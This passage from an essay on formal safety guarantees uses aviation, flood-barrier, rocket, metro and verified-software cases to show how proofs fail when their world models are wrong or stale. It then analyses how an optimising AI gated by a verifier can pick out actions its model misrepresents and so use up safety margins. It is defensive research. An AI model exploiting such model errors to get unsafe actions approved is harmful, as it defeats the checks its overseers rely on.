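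TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction to descend, so both aircraft descended. Fourteen seconds later, TCAS instructed the Boeing's crew to descend faster, which brought it closer to the Tupolev. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS instruction, and all 71 people on board died.

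TCAS II version 7.0 could reverse its advice during an encounter only if several conditions were met. One was that the aircraft's altitudes already differed by more than 100 feet in the direction that suited the new advice. These two aircraft had started about 50 feet apart and descended together. *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a pilot briefing from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, lists this limit as a factor in both Überlingen and a 2001 accident in Japan. The designers had set strict conditions because pilots would lose trust in a system that kept changing its advice.

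A simulation study by Eurocontrol confirmed that every alert had followed the design, and that the first advice would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had obeyed it. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. In Jackson's terms, the machine met its specification (S), but the assumptions about the world (W) included the claim that pilots follow the advice, which was false that night.

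The Tupolev crew had some reason to obey the controller. Their flight manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional instrument. The international rules left pilots free to use their best judgement, and the manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control. The BFU thought the system could work only if every crew always followed its advice, which the rules did not clearly require.

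This looks partly like a system moved to a new setting. The United States had required TCAS since 1993 and Europe since 2000, but Russia did not require it for domestic flights, and the Tupolev's operator had to install it to fly to Europe. But similar events occurred in American airspace. Version 7.0's model of pilots was wrong from the start, because controllers could always give contrary instructions and pilots could always follow them. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Safety analysis of upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009) traces the reversal rules to assumptions and engineering judgement that people had to reconsider after experience in service.

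### How often pilots did something else

Eurocontrol's specialists had predicted trouble with TCAS's rules for reversing its advice and started monitoring for it in 2001. Every programme that looked for late or missing reversals found some. In *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar counted 12 known events since the end of 2000, with eight in Europe, three in the United States and one in Japan.

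A radar station near Boston had been recording TCAS advice and aircraft movements since 1994. The recordings showed that fewer than half of the pilots responded both promptly and correctly, and that a fairly high share moved in the wrong direction.

Zeitlin and colleagues estimated the danger from a single large European airline, which had two such events in 14 months while its aircraft flew about 423,000 hours. They multiplied the rate of events by 0.0046, the estimated chance that one of them ends in a collision:

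2 / 423,000 ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ events per flight hour

4.7 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.0046 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per flight hour

Aircraft flew about 12.5 million hours a year in Europe, so this meant roughly one collision every four years, more than international safety targets allowed. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two events. Applying the same calculation to the 95 per cent confidence limits for the event rate gives a range from about one collision a year to one in 30 years.

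The repair made TCAS check whether its own aircraft was following the advice and, if not, base its predictions on the aircraft's actual movement instead of the expected one. The developers also relaxed the 100-foot condition. They had worked out an earlier form of the change before the collision, and Eurocontrol's simulation showed that it would have produced an instruction for the Boeing's crew to climb in time.

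Zeitlin and colleagues report simulations of the change with three models of air traffic. The table gives the risk of a near collision between two aircraft with TCAS, as a percentage of the risk without it.

| Traffic model | Crews that follow the advice | Version 7.0 | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | both | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| United States | one | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| Europe | both | 2.0% | 2.0% |
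| Europe | one | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| International standard | both | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| International standard | one | 42.2% | 32.0% |

The new logic cuts the risk by between an eighth and a quarter when one crew ignores its advice. Persuading that crew to follow the advice would cut the risk by at least three quarters. Training pilots makes the old assumption true more often, so it could reduce the risk more than a better model would.

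The simulations also showed that the change does slightly more harm than good if pilots follow more than about 99 per cent of the advice. The old logic was therefore slightly better at the level of compliance its designers had assumed. Judging by the Boston recordings, actual pilots followed far less than 99 per cent of the advice.

Version 7.1 also replaced a misleading phrase. Pilots who heard "adjust vertical speed" were supposed to slow their climb or descent, but some did the opposite, so they now hear "level off". The standard for the new version came out in June 2008. According to ACAS II Bulletin's *Version 7.1 is coming…* (2012), aircraft that already had version 7.0 could keep it in European airspace until December 2015, more than 13 years after Überlingen.

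### Advice computed from a model of traffic

The FAA began work on ACAS X, a successor to TCAS, to cope with unmanned aircraft and more crowded skies. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues explain in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015) that the designers of TCAS reasoned about the geometry of flight paths, whereas a computer derives ACAS X's advice from a statistical model of how aircraft move.

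For each situation s and each possible piece of advice a, the model gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that situation s′ comes next. The computer then calculates an expected cost:

cost(s, a) = immediate cost + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (lowest cost available in s′)

The sum covers every situation that could come next. A near collision carries a very high immediate penalty, and disturbing the pilots carries a low one. The computer calculates these sums in advance and stores the results in a table. In flight, ACAS X looks up its current situation, estimates values between the table's entries and chooses the advice with the lowest expected penalty. It also makes some corrections, such as when the ground is near.

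If traffic changes, engineers can estimate the probabilities again from new flight data, rerun the calculation and install the new table in aircraft. The program that reads the table can stay as it is. But recomputing helps only with changes that the model can represent. If a new kind of drone manoeuvred in response to something the table doesn't record, the new probabilities would capture its behaviour only on average. Aircraft also keep using the old table until the new one arrives.

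Jeannin and colleagues worked out a *safe region* for each piece of advice ACAS X can give, because they could not prove that the system prevents every collision. Two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to help. If the other aircraft is in the safe region, following the advice cannot lead to a near collision, which they define as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They proved this with a theorem prover and then compared the regions with the ACAS X table.

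For example, two aircraft might be flying level towards each other at the same height when one gets the instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The proof assumes that the pilot reacts within 5 seconds and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of g or more, about 8 feet per second squared. Reaching 25 feet per second takes 3.1 seconds and gains 39 feet. The other 61 feet take 2.4 seconds. If the aircraft stays level until the pilot reacts, it therefore needs

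5 + 3.1 + 2.4 = 10.5 seconds

to gain 100 feet. The instruction is safe if the aircraft are still more than 500 feet apart horizontally at that point. (The full proof also allows for a pilot who climbs or descends before reacting.) With the 9-second reaction time that Zeitlin and colleagues used for slow pilots, the climb would take 14.5 seconds.

The comparison covered about 649 billion combinations of position, speed and earlier advice. With a 3-second reaction time, the table's advice was either safe or impossible to improve on in 97.7 per cent of them. In the remaining 2.3 per cent, about 15 billion, it could lead to a near collision that different advice would have prevented.

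In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while another, 1,200 feet above it, descends at the same rate. If neither pilot changes anything, they will be about 1,000 feet apart vertically when their paths cross 22 seconds later. The table's advice is "do not climb", so the first aircraft levels off, and the second comes down to within 67 feet of its height. Jeannin and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the table's poor estimates of when the two aircraft would meet, and the designers began to improve those estimates.

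The 2.3 per cent can't be read as a collision risk, because the combinations aren't weighted by how often they occur and the table has more entries for the more dangerous distances. Some of the counterexamples may also be false alarms, since the proof assumes that advice stays in force forever, while ACAS X can correct it a second later. But the real errors had been in the table from the start, and the comparison exposed them while the system was still in development.

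The proofs about safe regions do not depend on the table. After a recalculation, engineers can keep the proofs and repeat only the comparison. They can also put in a longer reaction time without proving anything again. Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*, present a later proof that covers sequences of advice, which served to evaluate the final version of the table, run 15. (Jeannin and colleagues had examined run 13.)

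The proofs still rely on a model of the world. The 2015 version assumes perfect measurements, two aircraft that never turn, and an intruder that never changes its vertical speed. In the later journal account, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) claim only to determine when the advice is safe under a precise set of assumptions. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, criticise earlier analyses of TCAS and ACAS X for restricting the intruder so severely that their guarantees mean less in real encounters.

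The proof's assumption that pilots obey within seconds deserves at least as much attention. It had already failed at Überlingen, and most of the pilots recorded near Boston did not respond promptly and correctly. Those recordings are old, however, and training has probably improved since Überlingen.

Jeannin and colleagues discussed several ways to use the safe regions in flight, including checking each final piece of advice against them and replacing any that failed. This would put a verifier after an optimised controller, much as Dalrymple and colleagues propose for AI. The guarantee would hold whenever the model's assumptions did.

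### The Maeslant barrier and the rising sea

The Maeslant barrier, in service since 1997, has two huge floating gates that can close the waterway between Rotterdam and the North Sea. A computer system called BOS decides when to close it and can carry out the whole operation without human help. Tretmans, Wijbrans and Chaudron describe how the software was built in *Software Engineering with Formal Methods* (2001). The developers specified much of the design in the formal language Z. They also used a *model checker*, a program that explores every state a model can reach, to look for errors in the communication between BOS and the equipment it controls. They did not prove the finished program correct.

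The barrier was supposed to fail to close at most once in 1,000 attempts. In the mid-2000s, a reassessment put the figure closer to one in ten, and after improvements the authorities used a figure of one in 100. These estimates cover the machinery and the operators as well as the software, so they don't show that the formal methods failed. The original figure appears to have been too optimistic from the start, rather than made wrong by wear after 1997. Experience alone could hardly have corrected it, because the forecast water level didn't pass the normal closing threshold, 3 metres above the Dutch reference level, until December 2023.

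Rotterdam's flood risk depends on the sea as well as the barrier's failure rate. If dangerous storms come once in ten years, a barrier that fails to close once in 100 attempts will stay open in such a storm once in 1,000 years on average. If the sea rises until such storms come every year, that becomes once in 100 years, so the protection is ten times weaker even if the software and machinery have not changed.

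The designers allowed for a sea-level rise of about half a metre. Dutch climate scenarios now include rises of more than a metre by 2100 if emissions stay high. The barrier's safety case would go stale if the sea rose more than the designers allowed for. This rise is unusually easy to track because people have measured the sea level on the Dutch coast for well over a century.

### A reused program and a wet runway

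The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after lift-off on 4 June 1996. The inquiry board, led by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4 that calculated the rocket's position and movement. One instruction converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number always fitted on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast, so the number became too large and the navigation unit shut down. The backup unit, running the same program, had just failed in the same way.

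The programmers had analysed which conversions could overflow and had left this one unprotected because they believed its value was physically limited. Their reasoning was informal, but a valid formal proof based on Ariane 4's flight path would have reached the same conclusion. The system was then moved to a new setting, Ariane 5. Ariane 5's flight path was available, but the partners had agreed to leave it out of the unit's specification. When investigators later simulated the flight with that path, the failure appeared. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5.

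On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, and two people died. Its software kept the pilots from using some brakes in flight, where they would be dangerous. The wing panels that help slow the aircraft could open only if both main landing gear legs carried enough weight or the wheels were turning fast enough. Reverse thrust required weight on both legs.

The crew expected a crosswind, so they landed with one wing low, as pilots normally do. The right wheels touched the runway about nine seconds before the left ones and did not spin up normally on the wet surface. For those nine seconds, the software treated the aircraft as if it were still flying. The investigators also blamed the crew's decisions and the outdated wind report.

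In Jackson's terms, the designation of "on the ground" was too narrow. Like the indicator at Three Mile Island, it was wrong from the start, because airliners had always had to land on wet runways and in crosswinds. Airbus later reduced the weight that each leg had to carry for the aircraft to count as on the ground.

### A metro that keeps its assumptions true

Line 14 of the Paris metro opened in 1998 with driverless trains. Behm, Benoit, Faivre and Meynadier describe its safety software in *Météor* (1999). The developers used the *B method*, in which engineers start with an abstract specification and add detail step by step, proving each time that the new version still satisfies the previous one. The final version translates almost directly into a program. For line 14, this produced about 86,000 lines of Ada code and required some 27,800 proofs. The developers found no errors in the proved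 software during the tests that followed, and none has been reported in many years of service.

The proofs cover only the software, but the trains' safety also depends on brakes, track and passengers. Unlike the designers of TCAS, the operator can control much of this environment. The line runs in a closed tunnel with no level crossings, and platform doors keep people off the track. One organisation chooses the trains, maintains their brakes and decides who may work in the tunnel. The computers also encode their calculations in a way that reveals hardware errors, which protects against the kind of memory fault that Govindavajhala and Appel exploited.

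The line has gained extensions and new trains since 1998, but these changes were planned, and engineers knew about them before they entered service. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* (Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues, 2011) describes how Siemens reused B software on other railways. For each line, engineers checked that the track data had the properties that the general proof assumed. Ariane 5 needed the same kind of check, to see whether its flight path met the assumptions of its reused software.

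We can't attribute the safety record entirely to the proofs, because driverless metros built by other methods have also been safe. The closed track probably matters at least as much. Similar restrictions might be acceptable in a warehouse, but they wouldn't work on a city street, since nobody can put platform doors around ordinary traffic.

### Errors around verified code

A verified system can meet something its model leaves out in the software around it, as well as in its physical surroundings. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. The study found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the systems to the network and the disk, three were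 in the specifications, two were in the verification tools, and none were in the verified protocols.

The connecting code was supposed to make W true, for instance by delivering messages in the form the proof required. A developer who knows this can concentrate tests on a small part of the system, and Fonseca and colleagues built tools that detected 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. They found no protocol bugs, which is good evidence that the proofs ruled out the errors they covered.

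*Verifying Verified Code* (Priya, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examined a library of basic C functions that underlies much of Amazon's security software. Amazon's developers had written 169 small proofs, with specifications also in C so that ordinary programmers could read them. Priya and colleagues spent a year adapting the proofs to other tools. They report no new bugs in the library itself, although their appendix describes one function that could fail to recognise a block of zeros. They did not know whether this failure occurred in the software that customers used.

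They did find several errors in the specifications. One check never ran because it applied only when a number was both smaller than b − 5 and at least b + 5, which is impossible. A coverage report had shown that the line was never reached, but people seem to have missed it.

Another proof was supposed to confirm that a function detects when the result of a multiplication is too large, but it used the test for addition. The developers had limited one of the factors to zero or the largest possible value to save computing time, and the addition and multiplication tests give the same answer for those two values. When Priya and colleagues removed the limit, the proof failed. Amazon then corrected the test, but during verification the library replaces the function with that same test, so the corrected proof compares the test with itself and checks none of the code that customers run.

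The specifications contained these errors from the start, and several had been there for at least two years. Amazon reran its proofs whenever somebody changed the code, which catches code changes that violate the specification but not mistakes in the specification itself. Outsiders found the errors by using different tools with different assumptions, for example about whether a request for memory can fail. One report led Amazon to review all its proofs of this kind and fix many similar problems.

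### What the sample can show

We can't estimate how often verified systems fail from these cases. We know about them because something crashed, because a monitoring programme was looking for a particular event, or because researchers chose a system to examine. Nobody has counted the verified systems whose assumptions held, or those whose assumptions failed without consequences.

Most of the failures here came from errors that were present from the start, but this proportion is also unreliable. Investigators look for design faults, which make better stories than outdated numbers. Organisations often handle staleness through routine maintenance, as they did when TCAS had to fit the new distances between aircraft, and no accident report is written. The verified systems are a selective group too, because engineers are more likely to attempt a proof where the surroundings are already under control.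 Line 14's long record is therefore weak evidence of how long a fixed proof would last on an open road.

The cases can show that certain failures are possible. At Überlingen, a system followed its specification throughout and 71 people died. The cases also show that such a problem can persist for more than 13 years after specialists know about it, since aircraft could legally fly in Europe with the old reversal logic for that long after the collision.

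## How fast does a guarantee weaken, and how much margin prevents it?

Nearly all the flights that relied on the old TCAS logic after Überlingen were safe, although its model of pilots was wrong. An error in a world model does harm only in some situations. If people can limit how often those situations arise, they can calculate how long a proof remains useful and weigh that against the drawbacks of a wider model in which the error would no longer matter.

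### One chance in a million, many times over

Dalrymple and colleagues give the basic calculation in a footnote. Suppose somebody has proved, relative to a world model, that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) is safe for n steps. Suppose also that the model is wrong at each step with a probability of at most ε. The policy is then safe in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

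The footnote doesn't include the derivation, which is short. The model is wrong at a step if something happens that it doesn't allow. The probability that it is right is at least 1 − ε at the first step, and at least 1 − ε at each later step if it has been right until then. Multiplying these n factors gives (1 − ε)^n as a lower limit on the probability that the model is right at every step. If it is, the proof covers the real history, which is therefore safe.

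The true chance of safety can be higher, because an unexpected event doesn't always cause an accident. For example, the robot's brakes could be weak for a moment in an empty aisle without causing a collision.

The calculation assumes that ε limits the chance of an error at every step, whatever has happened before, and in every situation the policy leads to. It also assumes that the verifier's records are true at the start. The bound covers only the first error. A new floor counts once, at the first step where the robot brakes too weakly to match the model, and after that the bound does not limit the number of collisions.

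With ε at one in a million, the guarantee after 100,000 steps is about 90 per cent. If a step takes one second, that is 28 hours of operation. (This value of ε and those below are illustrative, not measurements.)

A constant ε describes a model with occasional errors. In a model that is going stale, ε grows. Suppose it rises by d = 10⁻⁹ at every step, so that after 100,000 steps it is about 100 times its original size. For small values the product is close to

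e^(−(nε + n²d/2))

which comes to about 0.6 per cent. If somebody restores the model to its original accuracy every m steps, n²d/2 shrinks to nmd/2.

| How often somebody restores the model | Guarantee after 100,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.6% |
| Every 10,000 steps | 55% |
| Every 1,000 steps | 86% |
| Every 100 steps | 90% |

Restoring the model every 100 steps instead of every 1,000 takes ten times as much work and adds only four percentage points, because the original ε then causes most of the loss. The figure of 0.6 per cent means that the proof no longer gives much reason to expect safety, not that the system will fail. Any confidence has to come from elsewhere.

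Estimating ε reliably is hard. After watching 3 million steps without seeing an error, an observer can be about 95 per cent confident that ε was below one in a million during those steps, if the steps were independent and alike. That bound may not hold for the next 3 million steps, because the world may have changed.

Slow change can also escape regular checks. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) describes a row of states in which the probability of moving to a state x rises from 0 in the first state to 1 in the last, in steps of only 1/n. A warehouse inspector who compares each month's braking with the previous month's could likewise pass the robot every time while its braking fell by half. The inspector should compare each measurement with the figure in the proof.

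### The same bound in probability theory and reinforcement learning

Some world models assign probabilities to outcomes instead of listing what is allowed. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved a matching theorem for these. If two systems can imitate each other's moves at every step with a loss of probability of at most ε, then the probability of any property that depends on k steps differs between them by at most

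1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

So a policy that is safe with probability p in the model is safe in the world with probability at least p minus this amount. The theorem concerns systems that make no choices, but Bian and Abate note that it can cover systems that do if the condition holds for every policy. The bound is tight because the difference is exactly this large for some pairs of systems, so it can't be improved without assuming more about the system.

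Spork and colleagues point out that the bound approaches 1 quickly as k grows, which makes it unsuitable for long periods. With no time limit, it can fail completely. In one of their examples, two states can be arbitrarily close, yet the system is certain to reach a goal from one and can never reach it from the other.

Tasks that end have a tighter bound. If the two systems agree on which states can no longer lead to an accident, their probabilities of an accident differ by at most ε times the expected number of steps until the accident happens or becomes impossible. For a delivery that takes 200 steps on average, with ε at one in a million, the difference is at most one in 5,000. But over 500 such deliveries, or about 100,000 steps, the added risk can again reach about 10 per cent.

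Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns which actions earn the most reward, call their version of the bound the *simulation lemma*. They describe the world as a *decision process*: in each state the program chooses an action, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state with some probability. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, the program in effect looks 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps ahead, and the expected total discounted reward of any policy (a rule for choosing actions) is at most 100.

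Suppose that a model has the right rewards but that its probabilities for the next state are off by up to ε. By the original lemma, the model's estimate of what a policy is worth is then off by at most

γε / (1 − γ)²

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) emphasizes that the error limit grows with the square of the planning horizon, so looking twice as far ahead roughly quadruples the possible error. For γ = 0.99, a policy can be worth at most 100. The error limit is 9.9 when ε = 0.001, but 495 when ε = 0.05, which is useless because it exceeds that maximum.

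Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the cause. The old proof lets the model misplace a further ε of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than there is. They track the overlap between model and world instead, which is still at least (1 − ε)ᵗ after t steps. Adding up the steps gives

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

which is 9.0 in the first case and 83 in the second.

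This bound is also tight, and its worst case applies well to a verifier. It involves two processes. One stays in a rewarding state forever, while the other has probability ε at each step of permanently entering a state with no reward. If the reward is 1 for every step before the first accident, the first process is a model in which accidents never happen, and the second is a world in which one happens with probability ε at each step. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this tightness that further progress has to come from training better models rather than from better analysis of the same models.

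### Why a good average is not enough

All these bounds need a limit on ε for every action the AI might take, but tests usually provide only an average over the actions the testers tried. That average is enough if the AI chooses actions the way the testers did, but it can be badly misleading if the AI searches for the best action it can find.

Suppose the AI considers 1,000 possible actions, and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being wrongly modelled. The chance that at least one of them is wrongly modelled is

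1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

The AI picks a wrongly modelled action only 0.1 per cent of the time if such actions look no better than the others, but 63 per cent of the time if they always look best. The model's average accuracy is the same either way. Real cases will lie in between.

An AI's choices are probably somewhat biased towards the errors. If the model treats a wet patch as dry, a shortcut across it looks attractive because the robot can take it at full speed in the model. The verifier doesn't remove this bias. It blocks the dangerous actions that its model represents correctly, so any dangerous action it approves results from an error in the model or the specification. An AI can find these actions without any ill intent, just by looking for the fastest approved route.

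Researchers have seen such selection in practice, though in learned models without a verifier. *World Models* (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a neural network's imitation of a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that extinguished the fireballs, but it worked only in the imitation. In *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), some policies for balancing a pendulum earned high rewards in the learned model and almost none in the environment it modeled. *RENEW* (2026) calls such *model exploitation* the central vulnerability of planning with learned models.

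*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real order is the reverse. The paper proves that if the AI can vary its policy continuously, every model is exploitable unless its ranking matches the real one exactly or treats all policies as equal. Restricting the AI to policies that perform nearly as well as possible doesn't prevent this. The proof covers worlds with finitely many states and actions.

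A wrong ranking may be trivial, however, so the paper also derives a *safe horizon*. Let g be the largest reversal somebody is willing to tolerate, so that the model never prefers one policy by more than g when the world prefers the other by more than g. This holds for every set of policies as long as the AI looks ahead no further than

H = ½ × (1 + g + √((1 − g)² + 4g/ε))

For g = 1, the reward of a single step, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√ε. With a model error of one in 10,000, the AI can look 101 steps ahead. With an error of one in a million, it can look 1,001 steps ahead, so planning about ten times as far ahead requires a hundredth of the error.

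These results apply more directly to an AI's planner than to a verifier. A verifier doesn't rank policies, so its guarantee isn't affected if the model puts two safe policies in the wrong order. A verifier needs a worst-case limit on ε. With that limit, the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ holds for every policy the verifier approves, so the guarantee doesn't weaken when the AI searches harder.

Stronger optimisation does not always find more errors either. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that sample many possible plans with planners that improve a plan step by step by following gradients. All of them overestimated their results by similar amounts, though following gradients might be expected to exploit a model's mistakes more. At the shortest planning distance, the average excess was between 2.05 and 2.19. The purely gradient-based planner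 was the most optimistic over longer distances, but the paper found no evidence that a planner combining both methods exploited the model more than sampling alone did. The 63 per cent is therefore an upper limit for the example, and how near an AI comes to it has to be measured.

Optimisation also uses up safety margins. With 1.5 m to the shelf, the warehouse verifier approves speeds up to about 2.1 m/s. A cautious driver might choose 1.5 m/s and could then stop in time even if the brakes delivered only 0.94 m/s², less than half the assumed minimum. An AI optimised to save time will drive at 2.1 m/s and hit the shelf if the brakes are even slightly weaker than assumed. The robot's safety record under the cautious driver would therefore reflect a margin that the specification never required.

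### An AI that changes what it is predicting

The value of ε depends on the AI's policy as well as the model, because the world responds to what the AI does. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a policy based on an estimated model can fail when people adapt to the policy.

Suppose that in the first month somebody walks in front of the robot, too close for it to stop, once in a million steps. By the end of the year, the robot's good safety record has led staff to rely on its stopping, and somebody walks too close once in 10,000 steps. The guaranteed probability of safety over 100,000 steps would fall from 90 per cent to less than one in 20,000, even though nobody had altered the robot or the floor. Longer testing before installation would not have revealed this, because the staff had not yet learned to trust the robot.

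Adding robots has a similar effect. A company with 1,000 robots runs 100 million steps in the time one robot takes to run 100,000. With ε still at one in a million, the guaranteed probability that none of them meets a modelling error is practically zero. If all the robots share one floor, their errors will tend to occur together, which makes an error-free period more likely than the bound suggests but also means that a change to the floor affects every robot on the same day.

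An AI can also carry the system into unfamiliar states, where earlier data provide little information. The survey of model-based reinforcement learning gives a second version of the simulation lemma for this case. It uses the average error on the collected data but adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected them. This term is likely to be large for a successful AI, since people usually want an AI to act differently from how they acted before.

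One defence is to treat the unknown as dangerous. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes a method called MOReL, in which a planner's model ends the run wherever there is too little data to predict what happens next, so the planner has no incentive to go there. A verifier could similarly refuse any action whose effects its model doesn't cover well, but only if it can detect which actions those are.

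### What a margin buys

Restoring a model keeps ε from growing. Widening the model lowers ε directly, because fewer real events fall outside what it allows.

Control engineers can prove that a system stays safe indefinitely. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates (2025)* does this with a *robust control invariant set*. From any state in this set, a controller can keep the system safe for the next short interval and return it to the set, as long as disturbances stay within given limits. The same argument applies to every later interval, so the proof doesn't weaken with time. Disturbances may still exceed the limits. If the chance of that is ε in each interval, independent of the others, then (1 − ε)ⁿ is the chance that they stay within the limits for n intervals.

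For the robot, the limit is the weakest braking, b, that the model allows. At speed v the stopping distance is at most 0.2v + v²/2b. With 1.5 m to the shelf, the highest speed the verifier can approve is

v = b × (√(0.04 + 3/b) − 0.2)

The table combines this speed with invented chances that the brakes turn out weaker than the model allows.

| Weakest braking allowed (m/s²) | Top speed (m/s) | Chance per step of weaker braking | Guarantee, 100,000 steps | Guarantee, 100 million steps |
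|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 90% | nearly 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 10⁻⁸ | 99.9% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 10⁻⁹ | 99.99% | 90% |

Cutting the assumed braking figure to a quarter reduces the robot's speed by less than half, because stopping distance depends mainly on the square of the speed. On these numbers, reducing the speed by about half makes the same guarantee last a thousand times as long. That gain depends on weak braking becoming rapidly rarer as it gets weaker. If the main danger is an oil spill that reduces braking to 0.3 m/s², lowering the assumed figure from 2 to 0.5 m/s² makes the robot slower but barely safer. The right margin depends on which changes are likely, and the proof doesn't supply that information.

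Engineers can add margin to probabilities as well as to physical limits. In a *robust decision process*, the model contains a set of possible probabilities for each move, and the planner prepares for the worst of them. Suppose the probability that a wheel locks is somewhere between zero and one in 100,000 per step. A verifier would have to use the highest value, so over 1,000 steps the highest chance of no locked wheels it could guarantee would be about 99 per cent. The guarantee would hold through any change in wear, supplier or weather that kept the probability within that range.

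### Calculating what a design can tolerate

An engineer can also start from a finished design and ask which changes in its surroundings it would survive. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) models the environment as a set of states with possible moves between them. A deviation adds moves that the original model ruled out. The paper's program calculates every set of added moves under which the system still meets its safety specification, but to which no further move can be added without violating it. Removing moves can't make the system unsafe, because every history that remains possible was already safe.

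Meira-Góes and colleagues applied this to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses, some of them fatal. Its X-ray beam is safe only if a metal part called the flattener is in place. In a model where the nurse follows the normal workflow, both the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20, pass verification. But the Therac-20 tolerates more deviations from that workflow. If a nurse selects the electron beam, moves the cursor back up and switches to X-rays, the Therac-20 waits for the flattener, while the Therac-25 can fire without it. When the researchers made the Therac-25's software ignore the keyboard until the flattener was in place, the two designs tolerated the same deviations.

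Ordinary verification had given both machines the same result, so a proof under a single fixed model could not have revealed the difference that the comparison found. Other designs did worse. A pump for pain medicine was safe as long as nobody unplugged it during treatment. A model of London's Oyster card system, which is supposed to prevent passengers from tapping in with one card and out with another, tolerated no deviations.

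The difficulty is the number of possible deviations. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (Shih, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a factory cell with one machine and a buffer that holds one part. Even this small model has 101 possible extra moves, which can be combined into 2¹⁰¹ sets, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. Most of the moves are physically absurd, such as a machine delivering parts it never received. Shih and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.2 pick out the feasible moves, and it chose 18. An exact check then showed that the verified controller tolerates 15 of these together.

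One change it can't tolerate resembles the travel agency's hidden fee. When a part fails to unload from the buffer, the controller still treats the buffer as empty and lets in another part, so the buffer overflows. The exact check is reliable for the 18 moves on the list, but there is no guarantee that the language model listed every feasible move, and any omission adds an unstated assumption.

Nobody can list every possible deviation in continuous quantities such as friction or mass. In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) define a controller's tolerance as the largest range of such quantities in which every run meets the specification. They consider it intractable to calculate this exactly for neural network controllers, so their program searches for the smallest change that causes a violation.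 It found violations in all six simulated systems they tested. On their normalised scale, the smallest harmful change it found was 0.256 for a cart balancing a pole but only 0.020 for a lunar lander. Such a search can show that a margin is too small, but it can't prove that a margin is large enough, because it may miss a smaller harmful change.

Some methods give a separate margin for each state. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) calculates how large a disturbance a verified controller can withstand in each state, counting a disturbance as tolerable if the system stays in its safe set. For the warehouse, this would show that weaker brakes matter a great deal next to a shelf and hardly at all in an open hall, so the company would know where to measure the floor first.

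### When a model allows too much

Several margins may each be workable alone but too large when combined. Suppose the robot has 1.5 m of free space and no one is allowed to bump into it while it is moving.

| What the model allows | Top speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Still obstacles, braking of at least 2 m/s² | 2.1 |
| People walking at up to 2 m/s, braking of at least 2 m/s² | 0.79 |
| People walking at up to 2 m/s, braking of at least 0.5 m/s² | 0.25 |
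| People on scooters at up to 6 m/s, braking of at least 0.5 m/s² | 0.02 |

At the last speed the robot needs about 40 seconds to travel a metre. If the free space shrinks below 1.2 m, the verifier can't approve any movement, because a scooter covers that distance in the 0.2 seconds before the brakes act. None of the assumptions is absurd, but the model combines the fastest person with the worst floor at every moment, and perhaps nobody rides a scooter on the slippery part. If the model recorded where people ride scooters, the verifier could approve higher speeds, but the guarantee would depend on one more assumption that might fail.

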